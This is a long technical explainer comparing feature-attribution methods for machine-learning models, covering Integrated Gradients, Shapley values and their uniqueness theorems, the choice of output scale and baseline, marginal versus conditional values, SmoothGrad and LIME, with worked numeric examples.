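Proportionality and independence of units together lead to the Aumann–Shapley method, and so to Integrated Gradients. Demand monotonicity leads to the weighted averages over orders, and adding symmetry makes the weights equal, which gives Shapley values. Friedman and Moulin also prove that no method of the kind they study can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity, so Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity and Shapley values violate proportionality.

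The cubed sum shows that Shapley values can violate proportionality. Suppose a model adds two debts, of 5 and 1, and cubes the total to get a risk score. The Shapley values are 170 for the large debt and 46 for the small one, or 34 and 46 per unit, although the score depends only on the total. If the borrower splits the large debt into two loans of 2.5, the score stays the same, but the small debt's Shapley value falls from 46 to 39.75. The explanation therefore depends partly on how the borrower divides the debt. Integrated Gradients gives the small debt 36 in both cases.

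The minimum function shows how Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. With an income limit of 1 and a collateral limit of 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole loan of 1 to income. If the income limit rises to 4, the loan grows to 3, but income's credit falls to 0 and collateral gets all 3. An applicant who compared the two explanations might think that income no longer mattered, or even that earning more had hurt. Under Shapley values, the credit for income would rise from 0.5 to 1.5.

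Which fault is worse depends on the model and the audience. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. It fits best when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as debts or dollars invested. But if we accept it in that case, it and the other requirements together determine the attribution for every model, including models with features nobody would add together, such as age and income.

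### The uniqueness theorem of 2017 and its counterexamples

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to set Integrated Gradients apart from other attribution methods. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

Implementation invariance requires the attribution to depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its layers compute it. Some popular methods violate this requirement. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values one layer at a time. If a network computes x1·x2·x3 as (x1·x2)·x3, Deep SHAP gives (¼, ¼, ½) at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. If the network computes x1·(x2·x3) instead, Deep SHAP gives (½, ¼, ¼). Shapley values for the whole function are ⅓ for each input in both cases.

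The 2017 paper already acknowledged that an average of several path methods satisfies the same requirements as a single one, so Shapley values satisfy them too. The paper favored Integrated Gradients partly because the method is simpler and takes much less computation.

Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the claim about symmetry. When symmetry applies, the two features have to change together along the path, but symmetry doesn't restrict the path when they start or end at different values. A method could therefore use the straight line when symmetry applies and a different path when it doesn't.

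Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example, for features between 0 and 1, of a method that satisfies symmetry without following a straight line. A feature that has to move a distance d has covered a fraction t^(d²) of it at time t, so features with equal distances move together and symmetry holds. For x1·x2 at (1, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises by 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.25, while this method gives 0.4 to x1 and 0.1 to x2 because x2 covers more of its distance early on. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without some justification, but they argue that symmetry alone doesn't justify using it.

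Lundstrom and colleagues found a more serious problem with the claim that only path methods qualify. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken the claim from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), which represents additive cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods. Cost-sharing theory usually assumes that a larger order never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Moulin and Vohra, for example, build both assumptions into their definitions in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (2003). A neural network's output can fall when an input increases, and attributions can be negative, so a theorem about cost sharing doesn't automatically apply.

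The assumptions matter because they rule out detours. Take x1·x2 again, now with the explained input (1, 0) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at both points and x2 has the same value at both, so we'd expect an attribution of (0, 0), which is what the straight line gives. Lundstrom and colleagues instead go from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0):

- On the way to (0, 1), x2 rises but the output stays at 0, because x1 is 0.
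- On the way to (1, 1), x1 rises and takes the output to 1, so x1 gets +1.
- On the way to (1, 0), x2 falls and takes the output back to 0, so x2 gets −1.

The result is (1, −1). This method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance, but averaging attributions over routes without backtracking could not produce this result.

A detour can also produce attributions of any size. In the running example, Lundstrom and colleagues use a path that goes once around the edge of the square and then follows the straight line. The loop moves 1 from x1's attribution to x2's, changing the result from (1/3, 2/3) to (−2/3, 5/3). Each further lap moves another 1. The earlier attribution (5, −4) comes from four laps in the opposite direction, followed by changing x2 first and x1 second.

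To exclude detours, they add a requirement called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its explained value never lowers the output, then no feature may get a negative attribution. The methods that satisfy this requirement along with completeness, linearity and the dummy property are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never backtrack. The theorem covers smooth models, and they extend it to networks with creases under some technical conditions.

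Sundararajan and Najmi had meanwhile published their own uniqueness results for both methods, in which they reduced every attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this reduction has the same gap, because it also assumes that shares are non-negative without requiring it. They also show that requiring non-decreasing positivity closes the gap.

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, also made a mistaken uniqueness claim, but for a different reason. It replaced symmetry with other requirements and claimed that only Shapley values meet them. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that always switching the features in one fixed order meets them too. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where each feature is nearly always 0 in the data, the fixed order x1, x2, x3 gives nearly everything to x3, while Shapley values give about ⅓ to each feature.

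### The repaired theorems of 2025

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025, proves four corrected uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients. Each starts from a class of methods and adds requirements until only Integrated Gradients remains:

| Methods considered | Requirements | Where Shapley values fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single routes without backtracking | Symmetry, independence of units | They use many routes |
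| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, independence of units, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy property, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Methods for very smooth models | Division of products by exponents, continuity | Division by exponents |

In the theorem about single routes, the requirement that attributions not depend on the features' units closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. We can rescale every feature that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1. These features then all have the same start and end values, so symmetry always applies and they have to move together. Undoing the rescaling gives the straight line.

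Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never larger than another's anywhere between the baseline and the explained input, its contribution per unit of change is not larger either. The two features can belong to different models. In the cubed sum, the slopes are equal everywhere, so the contributions per unit must be equal. Integrated Gradients gives 36 per unit for both features, while Shapley values give 34 and 46. For networks with creases, the theorem needs either a slightly stronger version of this requirement or non-decreasing positivity in addition to it.

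In the last row, continuity means that if we approximate a model by longer and longer sums of products of powers, the attributions for these sums must approach those for the model. Deciding how to divide a single product therefore determines the attributions for the sums and for the model.

Much of this has precedents in economics. In 1982, building on the work of Aumann and Shapley, Louis Billera and David Heath proved in *Allocation of Shared Costs* that only one procedure for sharing costs has four desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* lists at least seven later uniqueness results for the same method. Economists have not settled on it as the only fair way to share costs, because other methods also have uniqueness theorems. *Cost Allocation with Variable Production and the Shapley Value* (2019) reviews such theorems for both Shapley-value and Aumann–Shapley rules.

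The corrected theorems are valid, so anyone who accepts all the requirements in a row of the table has to use Integrated Gradients, just as anyone who accepts demand monotonicity and the axioms that go with it has to use Shapley values. But in every row, the requirement that singles out Integrated Gradients is one that a user of Shapley values would reject. We therefore have little reason to prefer a method for being the only one that satisfies certain axioms unless we want those axioms for the model at hand. Even the dummy property is open to dispute in economics. Moulin and Vohra note that post offices charge the same for rural and urban letters although the costs differ, and many people think this is fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest using the special requirements to identify the situations that suit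 Integrated Gradients.

### Computing the attributions

A computer can't evaluate the slopes at every point on the line, so it takes m evenly spaced points and averages:

φi ≈ (xi − x'i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xi (x' + (k/m)·(x − x')), for k = 1, …, m

One gradient computation gives the slopes for all features, so the number of computations doesn't depend directly on the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output was highly nonlinear.

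They also recommend checking completeness by adding up the attributions, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x'), and increasing m if the two don't match. In the running example, ten steps give attributions of 0.385 and 0.77, which add up to 1.155 instead of 1, so the check fails. It takes 31 steps to get within 5%. Most of this error comes from using the slopes at the end of each step, where they are largest. If we use the midpoints instead, ten steps give a total of 0.9975.

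The completeness check can miss errors that cancel. For x1³ − x2³ at (1, 1), the correct attribution is (1, −1). Ten steps give (1.155, −1.155), which still adds up to the correct total of 0. It is safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change. The check also can't show whether we chose the right method, since the detour that gave (1, −1) for x1·x2 passes it.

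Shapley values work for any kind of model because they require only its outputs. Integrated Gradients requires gradients, which rules out models such as tree ensembles, whose output changes in jumps. But computing exact Shapley values generally requires running the model on every combination of baseline and explained values, which means 1,024 runs for ten features and about a million for twenty. This is infeasible even for a small image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features.

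The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. Even then, a single order for the small image takes about 10,000 model runs, while Integrated Gradients takes at most a few hundred gradient computations.

The completeness check can't show how accurate such a sample is, because the changes along any single order already add up to f(x) − f(x'). The error depends on how much the attributions vary from one order to the next and on how many orders are sampled. In the running example, x1 gets either 0 or 1 in each order, so an average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. Anyone who reports sampled Shapley values should also report this error, especially when two features are close in the ranking.

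The two methods also run the model on different kinds of artificial input. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the original picture, while Shapley values use copies in which some pixels are replaced with black. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some of these copies are so unlike the training data that they distort the attributions, but they did not test this.

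## Choosing the output scale, the baseline and the meaning of an absent feature

Shapley values can give different attributions for the same prediction, depending on the scale of the model's output, the baseline, and what it means to leave a feature out. These choices matter even for additive models, so this source of disagreement is separate from how interactions are divided.

### The output scale

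A logistic model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. It adds up the effects of its features to get the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. It then converts the log-odds into a probability. Take a model with two features that can each be 0 or 1:

log-odds = −1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2

The explained input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The model is additive in log-odds, so each feature gets an attribution of 2 on that scale. It isn't additive in probability, because the conversion from log-odds follows an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 and 1. The probability is 0.269 at the baseline, 0.731 with one feature switched on and 0.953 with both. Whichever feature we switch on first adds 0.462, and the other adds 0.222. The difference of −0.24 is an interaction that exists only on the probability scale.

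A bank might instead want to explain its decision, which we can write as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The result then depends on the cut-off:

| Output | Feature switched on first | Feature switched on second |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.462 | 0.222 |
| Approval if the probability is at least 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval if the probability is at least 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Shapley values would still divide the total equally in every row, because the two features play identical roles. In less symmetrical cases, the scale can change which feature comes first and even whether a feature counts for or against the applicant. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million inputs to a logistic model with two independent features, and compared each prediction with the average over the data. In one setting, the average log-odds was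 1 and the two features' effects had standard deviations of 2 and 1:

| Scales compared | Opposite signs | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Probability and decision | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.9% | 10.8% |

When the effects were a hundred times smaller, log-odds and probability almost always agreed, because a short stretch of the curve is nearly straight.

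The opposite signs come from comparing with an average. With a single baseline, a feature that raises the log-odds also raises the probability, whatever the other features are. Suppose instead that the comparison is with an average, both features are at their averages, and the average log-odds is positive. Both Shapley values are then zero in log-odds but positive in probability. This is because fixing a feature removes some of the variation in the log-odds, and that variation lowers the average probability where the probability curve flattens.

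Kumar and Chandran advise choosing the scale by how the bank uses the model. If the bank uses it to estimate expected losses, it should explain the probability, and if it uses it to approve or refuse applications, it should explain the decision. This is sensible, but as they also point out, attributions for decisions jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side can get very different explanations. Log-odds avoid the jump but are hard to explain to a customer. A contribution of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and how much that changes the probability depends on the applicant's starting probability.

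### The baseline

For the running example, x1·x2² at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives (1/3, 2/3) under Integrated Gradients and (1/2, 1/2) under Shapley values. With a baseline of (1, 0), the output still rises from 0 to 1, but only x2 changes, so both methods give (0, 1). With a baseline of (0, 1), both give (1, 0). In this example, changing the baseline affects the attributions more than switching between the two methods. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with x1·x2, and note that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

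These are the usual baselines:

| Baseline | What it assumes | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros, such as a black image | Zero means that nothing is there | Zero may be an ordinary value |
| The average input | The average is neutral | No real input may look like it |
| A blurred copy of the image | The information is in the fine detail | Colours and large shapes remain |
| Many samples from the data | The sampled population is the right comparison | The average can hide very different comparisons |

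A feature gets no credit if it has the same value in the explained input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a cat's black fur gets no credit, however much the model relies on it. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, a large patch of even colour gets almost no credit, because blurring barely changes it.

With an all-zeros baseline, attributions can also depend on an arbitrary coding decision. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data record men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If they record men as 1, it gets −10, although the model's predictions are the same, because the zero baseline now represents a woman instead of a man. Using the average as the baseline removes this problem but compares the man with someone who is half male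 and half female. Higgs and colleagues also warn that with many features, the average input is often one that never occurs.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) defends the black image as a baseline. It argues that people and models both process a picture through its pixel values, whose natural starting point is zero. It concedes that an object detector still reports objects and scores when given a completely black image. This seems to undermine its case, since an image that looks empty to a person may not be a neutral input for the model.

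In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 ways of blanking out an image, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. With most of them, the model still confidently predicted a class when they blanked out the whole image. None of the 11 removed the information in an image without producing something very unlike the training data. Filling the gap with a realistic background doesn't solve the problem either, because if a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the missing background will put the snow back.

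They propose searching for a baseline image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the others, but it looks very different for different models, so attributions for two models would no longer be directly comparable. It also depends on the network's internal layers, so two networks that compute the same function could get different baselines.

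The choice of baseline can greatly change a method's measured performance, and even which of two methods scores higher. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares several methods on 500 photographs, using a score where higher is better. With an all-zeros image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 and Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that adapts its path to the model, scored 0.254. With the average colour, they scored 0.272 and 0.332. With a blurred copy of the photograph, Integrated Gradients scored slightly higher, at 0.304 against 0.288.

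Such scores need some caution because the tests often use a baseline themselves. The popular Deletion test replaces an attribution's highest-ranked pixels and measures how fast the model's score falls. Picard and colleagues used it to rank more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking changed with the replacement. They also proved that this happens for linear models. If the test sets pixels to zero, each pixel changes the output by its slope times its value, so Integrated Gradients is among the best methods. If the test adds random noise to the pixels, the average change is proportional to the slope alone, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best.

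Many researchers try to avoid choosing one baseline by averaging over several. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews some of these approaches, including Expected Gradients, and says that averaging makes the results more stable in practice. But the average may not match the attribution from any individual baseline. In the running example, if half the baselines are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average attribution is (½, ½), although each baseline gives all the credit to one feature.

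Averaging also gives more credit to unusual values. Suppose a model adds two independent features, x1 and x2, each either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input being explained. If x1 is 2 in 90% of the data and x2 is 2 in 10%, x1 gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the features alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think it is the right result, because the rarer value does more to explain why this prediction differs from the average. Their view is more convincing if the question is about the difference from an average.

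A baseline is often more useful when it reflects the comparison the user cares about. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a model flags a tissue slide as containing a tumour by comparing the slide with samples from tumour-free slides. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender could explain a refusal using a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. This helps the applicant, but it gives age an attribution of zero, which an auditor should not take as evidence that the model ignores age.

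### Two meanings of an absent feature

When we compare a prediction with a whole dataset, the Shapley formula needs a value v(S) for each group of features S, which represents the output when only the features in S are present. There are two common definitions. The marginal value keeps the features in S as they are in the explained input and draws all the others from the data, without checking whether the combination makes sense:

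v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value is the average output for cases that match the explained input on the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here X is a random input from the data, X_rest is the part of it outside S, and E is the average. If S contains only a person's height of 190 cm, the marginal value combines that height with the weights of people of all heights, while the conditional value uses only the weights of people who are 190 cm tall. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses two other common names, "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional. The two definitions give the same attributions if the features are independent, but generally different ones if they are not.

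Janzing and colleagues show the difference with the model f(x1, x2) = x1. The two features are always equal in the data, and are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the explained input (1, 1), the values are:

| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |

The model never uses x2, but anyone who knows that x2 is 1 also knows that x1 is 1, so the conditional definition gives x2 half the credit. If both features instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional attribution of x2 is ρ·x2/2, which shrinks as the correlation weakens.

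Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which an unused feature gets a large attribution. The model is y², and the unused feature is x. Nearly all the data are split equally between the points (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a very rare third point at (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25, which is 22.5 above the average of 2.5. Since x is 5 only when y is 5, either value is enough to predict the output exactly, so the conditional attribution is 11.25 for each feature. The marginal attribution is 0 for x and 22.5 for y.

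Both of these models are additive, so the ambiguity has nothing to do with interactions. The uniqueness proof for additive models relied on the dummy property, and conditional attributions don't satisfy it. They do satisfy completeness, with the average output in place of f(x'), and linearity. (Sundararajan and Najmi say that linearity fails too, but their example drops the unused feature from each separate model and then restores it for the sum. With the same two features throughout, the attributions add up correctly.)

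A third definition draws every absent feature separately, which also ignores the correlations among the absent features themselves. This can change even the sum of the attributions. If the model is x1·x2 and the two features are always equal, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise, the average output is 0.5 in the data but 0.25 when the features are drawn separately. The attributions at (1, 1) then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this definition's explanations the clearest, even though it creates the least realistic inputs of the three.

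### The model's function or realistic data

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal definition on causal grounds. They distinguish between observing that a feature has some value and setting it to that value. If we observe that someone is tall, we learn that they probably weigh more. If we type a larger height into the computer and leave the weight alone, the weight stays as it was. An attribution is supposed to measure how a program's inputs affect its output, so the relevant act is typing in a value. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, and in the notation of causal inference

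E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

which is the marginal value. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of how height affects weight in the real world, because it concerns only the inputs to the program. For the same reason, it doesn't tell anyone what would happen if a real person changed.

The original theory behind SHAP used the conditional definition, but the software approximated it with marginal values, which were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal values are the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to bring the approximation closer to the conditional values were making SHAP worse.

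The argument is correct about what marginal values measure, but whether users want to measure it is a separate question. Suppose again that x1 and x2 are always equal and are 1 half the time, and compare three models at (1, 1):

| Model | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| x2 | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
| 11·x1 − 10·x2 | (5.5, −5) | (¼, ¼) |

The three models give the same output for every input that can occur. Their marginal attributions differ because they depend on impossible inputs such as (1, 0), and in the last row they are many times larger than the difference of ½ they should explain. These attributions are useful to a developer who wants to know what will happen if one data feed breaks, since the third model would fail badly, but they may distract someone who only wants to understand predictions about real people. *shapr* (2025), which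 presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

The same conflict arises in fairness audits. Suppose a lender's model ignores an applicant's ethnicity but uses their postcode, which is correlated with it. The marginal attribution for ethnicity is zero, which is right if the legal test is whether the model uses ethnicity. The conditional attribution is generally not zero, which can alert an auditor that postcode is acting as a substitute, but it can't show that the model uses ethnicity directly. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model uses.

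*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the marginal and conditional definitions on two tasks. Marginal values were the better guide for changing a model's prediction. In a biological study, where the aim was to find the features that really affect the outcome, conditional values found more of these features than marginal values did when the model had been trained to use few features. Marginal values found more than before when the model was instead trained to spread its weight over correlated features. A scientist can therefore deal with correlated features either when training the model or when explaining it.

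Conditional values are also much harder to compute. The obvious method is to average the outputs for people in the data who match the explained person, but few people match exactly on several measurements. If no two people share a value on any measurement, knowing any one measurement identifies the person, and all the features get equal attributions whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this with a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features. The other seven already received non-zero conditional attributions, and after a tiny amount of noise was added to the data, all ten received identical ones. The fault lies in exact matching rather than in the conditional definition, and accepting near matches or modelling how the features depend on each other can reduce it. But the analyst must then decide what counts as near, or trust the model of those dependences.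 Chen and colleagues point out that the true conditional averages are unknown for real data, so the accuracy of the estimates is hard to check. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) finds that neither definition is reliable for text. In its test case, a model correctly classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Both random replacement words and words chosen to fit the context led to wrong rankings of the words' importance. One reason is that the replacements carry information of their own. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but changing "plot" to "practice" raised it to 51%. Lu recommends replacements that reveal nothing about the label. This seems sound, although the "correct"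 ranking in this example came from testing rankings that researchers had proposed, so it is not an independent standard.

Both the conditional and the marginal definitions are in current use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional definition as the standard one, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) says that most of the commonly used software takes the marginal approach. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, offers the marginal definition and an approximation to the conditional one. If a report gives "SHAP values" without naming the definition, readers therefore can't tell whether a non-zero value means that the model uses the feature.

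## Describing the model near the input: gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values require choosing a baseline or defining what an absent feature means. The gradient requires neither, because it describes only how the output responds to small changes around the explained input. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many slightly altered versions of the input, and LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered versions of the input.

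### The gradient and gradient × input

The gradient attribution of a feature is the model's slope in that feature at the explained input:

φi = ∂f/∂xi (x)

In the running example, x1·x2², the slopes are x2² and 2·x1·x2, so the attribution at (1, 1) is (1, 2). This attribution is unique, even though the whole change from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is due to interaction. Each slope measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, so there is no joint effect to divide.

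Many programs multiply each slope by the feature's value, which gives gradient × input:

φi = xi · ∂f/∂xi (x)

Sundararajan and colleagues trace gradient × input to the practice of debugging linear models by looking at each coefficient times the feature's value. It estimates each feature's contribution relative to an all-zero baseline, and is exact for linear models but can be far off for others. In the running example, the attributions add up to 3 instead of 1. For a single product of powers, dividing gradient × input by the sum of the exponents gives the Integrated Gradients attributions with an all-zero baseline, which are (1/3, 2/3) here. The two methods then rank the features in the same order but give different totals.

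As the earlier example of two investments showed, slopes and contributions can differ even without interactions. For a linear model

f(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn

the gradient is the list of weights wi, while every complete method that uses a single baseline and satisfies linearity and the dummy property gives wi·(xi − x'i). The additive loan model shows how much this matters:

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × input | Contribution relative to the typical successful applicant |
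|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 240 | 60 |
| Debt | −5 | −100 | −50 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −90 | −90 |

The features rank differently by size in each column, and all the columns are correct. The gradient gives the effect of another thousand dollars or another missed payment. Gradient × input compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no missed payments, and the last column compares the applicant with a typical successful applicant. A disagreement between a gradient and a Shapley value therefore doesn't show that the model contains interactions.

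### SmoothGrad

The gradients of a neural network can change sharply over tiny distances. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and tracked the gradients for one pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradients fluctuated strongly. This may be why pictures of gradients often show scattered dots that look meaningless to people, though the researchers acknowledge that the dots could also reflect what the network uses.

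Their remedy has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature.
2. Compute the gradient at each copy.
3. Average the gradients.

As a formula,

φi ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xi (x + εk), for k = 1, …, n

where εk is the noise added to copy k. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues suggest a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They saw little further change in the pictures beyond 50 copies.

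In the running example, the average of many copies approaches

(1 + σ², 2)

The slope in x1 is x2², and noise raises its average by σ². The slope in x2 is 2·x1·x2, whose average stays at 2 because the noise in x1 and x2 is independent. With σ = 0.2 the attribution is (1.04, 2), close to the gradient. Once σ exceeds 1, x1 ranks above x2.

Neither ranking is wrong, because SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function, the average output over noisy copies of the input. In the running example, this function is x1·(x2² + σ²), and its slopes at (1, 1) are 1 + σ² and 2. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) lists input noise among the ways of explaining a smooth substitute for the model. It makes sense to choose σ to match the size of the input changes of interest and to report it, since an attribution map may look smoother only because the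 function being explained is smoother.

The noise can also produce impossible inputs. If a pixel is already at the format's maximum brightness, half of its noisy copies exceed that maximum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values, and reports their share as up to 12.6% in a simple experiment.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results mostly by eye. In 200 randomly chosen photographs, they found SmoothGrad highlighted the main object more coherently than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did. Such coherence is weak evidence that the attributions are right. If a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a correct map should highlight the snow, but a viewer would probably rate it poorly for missing the wolf.

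SmoothGrad maps often show only the absolute values of the slopes. Smilkov and colleagues found this clearer for photographs, where the sign depends on the background. The slopes are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. But Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison because these maps don't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. In the loan model, income would get 4 and debt 5, so an applicant couldn't tell that income raises the score.

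The result also depends on whether a program takes absolute values before or after averaging. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the slopes at noisy copies are positive as often as negative, so their average is 0. If the program takes absolute values first, the average for σ = 1 is about 1.6. In both cases, the results no longer satisfy linearity.

### Saturation

A model saturates when its output stops responding to a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, is a very small neural network:

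f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 2 the methods give:

| Method | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.159 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |

The slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so SmoothGrad gives the probability that the noise moves the input below 1. This probability stays below one half for any σ. SmoothGrad was designed to average out rapid fluctuations, and it helps with saturation only if the noise is wide enough to reach inputs where the slope is not zero.

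Sundararajan and colleagues found that saturation can make gradient maps of photographs highlight irrelevant features, since the relevant ones may already have had their full effect.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction as follows:

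1. Divide the input into parts that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels, called segments, in a photograph.
2. Create altered copies by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out segments.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
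5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs, and report its coefficients as the attributions.

The fit minimises

Σ weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z'))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z' is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts are on, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K parts. They choose these with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the chosen parts by ordinary least squares.

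The public software differs from this description in several ways. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe its default settings:

| Setting | Photographs | Tables of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Segments found by an algorithm | Each feature's range, cut into four bins with a quarter of the data in each |
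| Meaning of "off" | The segment has its average colour | The feature has a value from another bin |
| Altered copies | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | √(0.75 · number of features) |
| Ridge penalty | 1 | 1 |

The ridge penalty adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity being minimised, which pulls them towards zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by explaining classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible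 feature rose from 12 to 25. Both results show that LIME can reveal which features a model uses, but not that the sizes of its coefficients are meaningful.

For the running example, let "off" mean 0, and suppose we sample all four on/off combinations equally often. Give each copy a weight of p to the power of the number of features switched off, so that p near 1 corresponds to a wide kernel and p near 0 to a narrow one. Under these weights, the coefficient of x1 is its average effect over the two states of x2. Switching on x1 adds 1 if x2 is on and nothing if x2 is off. The state with x2 on has a share 1/(1 + p) of the weight, so

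φ1 = φ2 = 1/(1 + p)

LIME gives (½, ½) with a wide kernel, the same as Shapley values, and nearly (1, 1) with a narrow one. The narrow kernel counts almost the full interaction for each feature, as Occlusion-1 does. Between these extremes, the kernel width determines how much of the interaction LIME counts twice.

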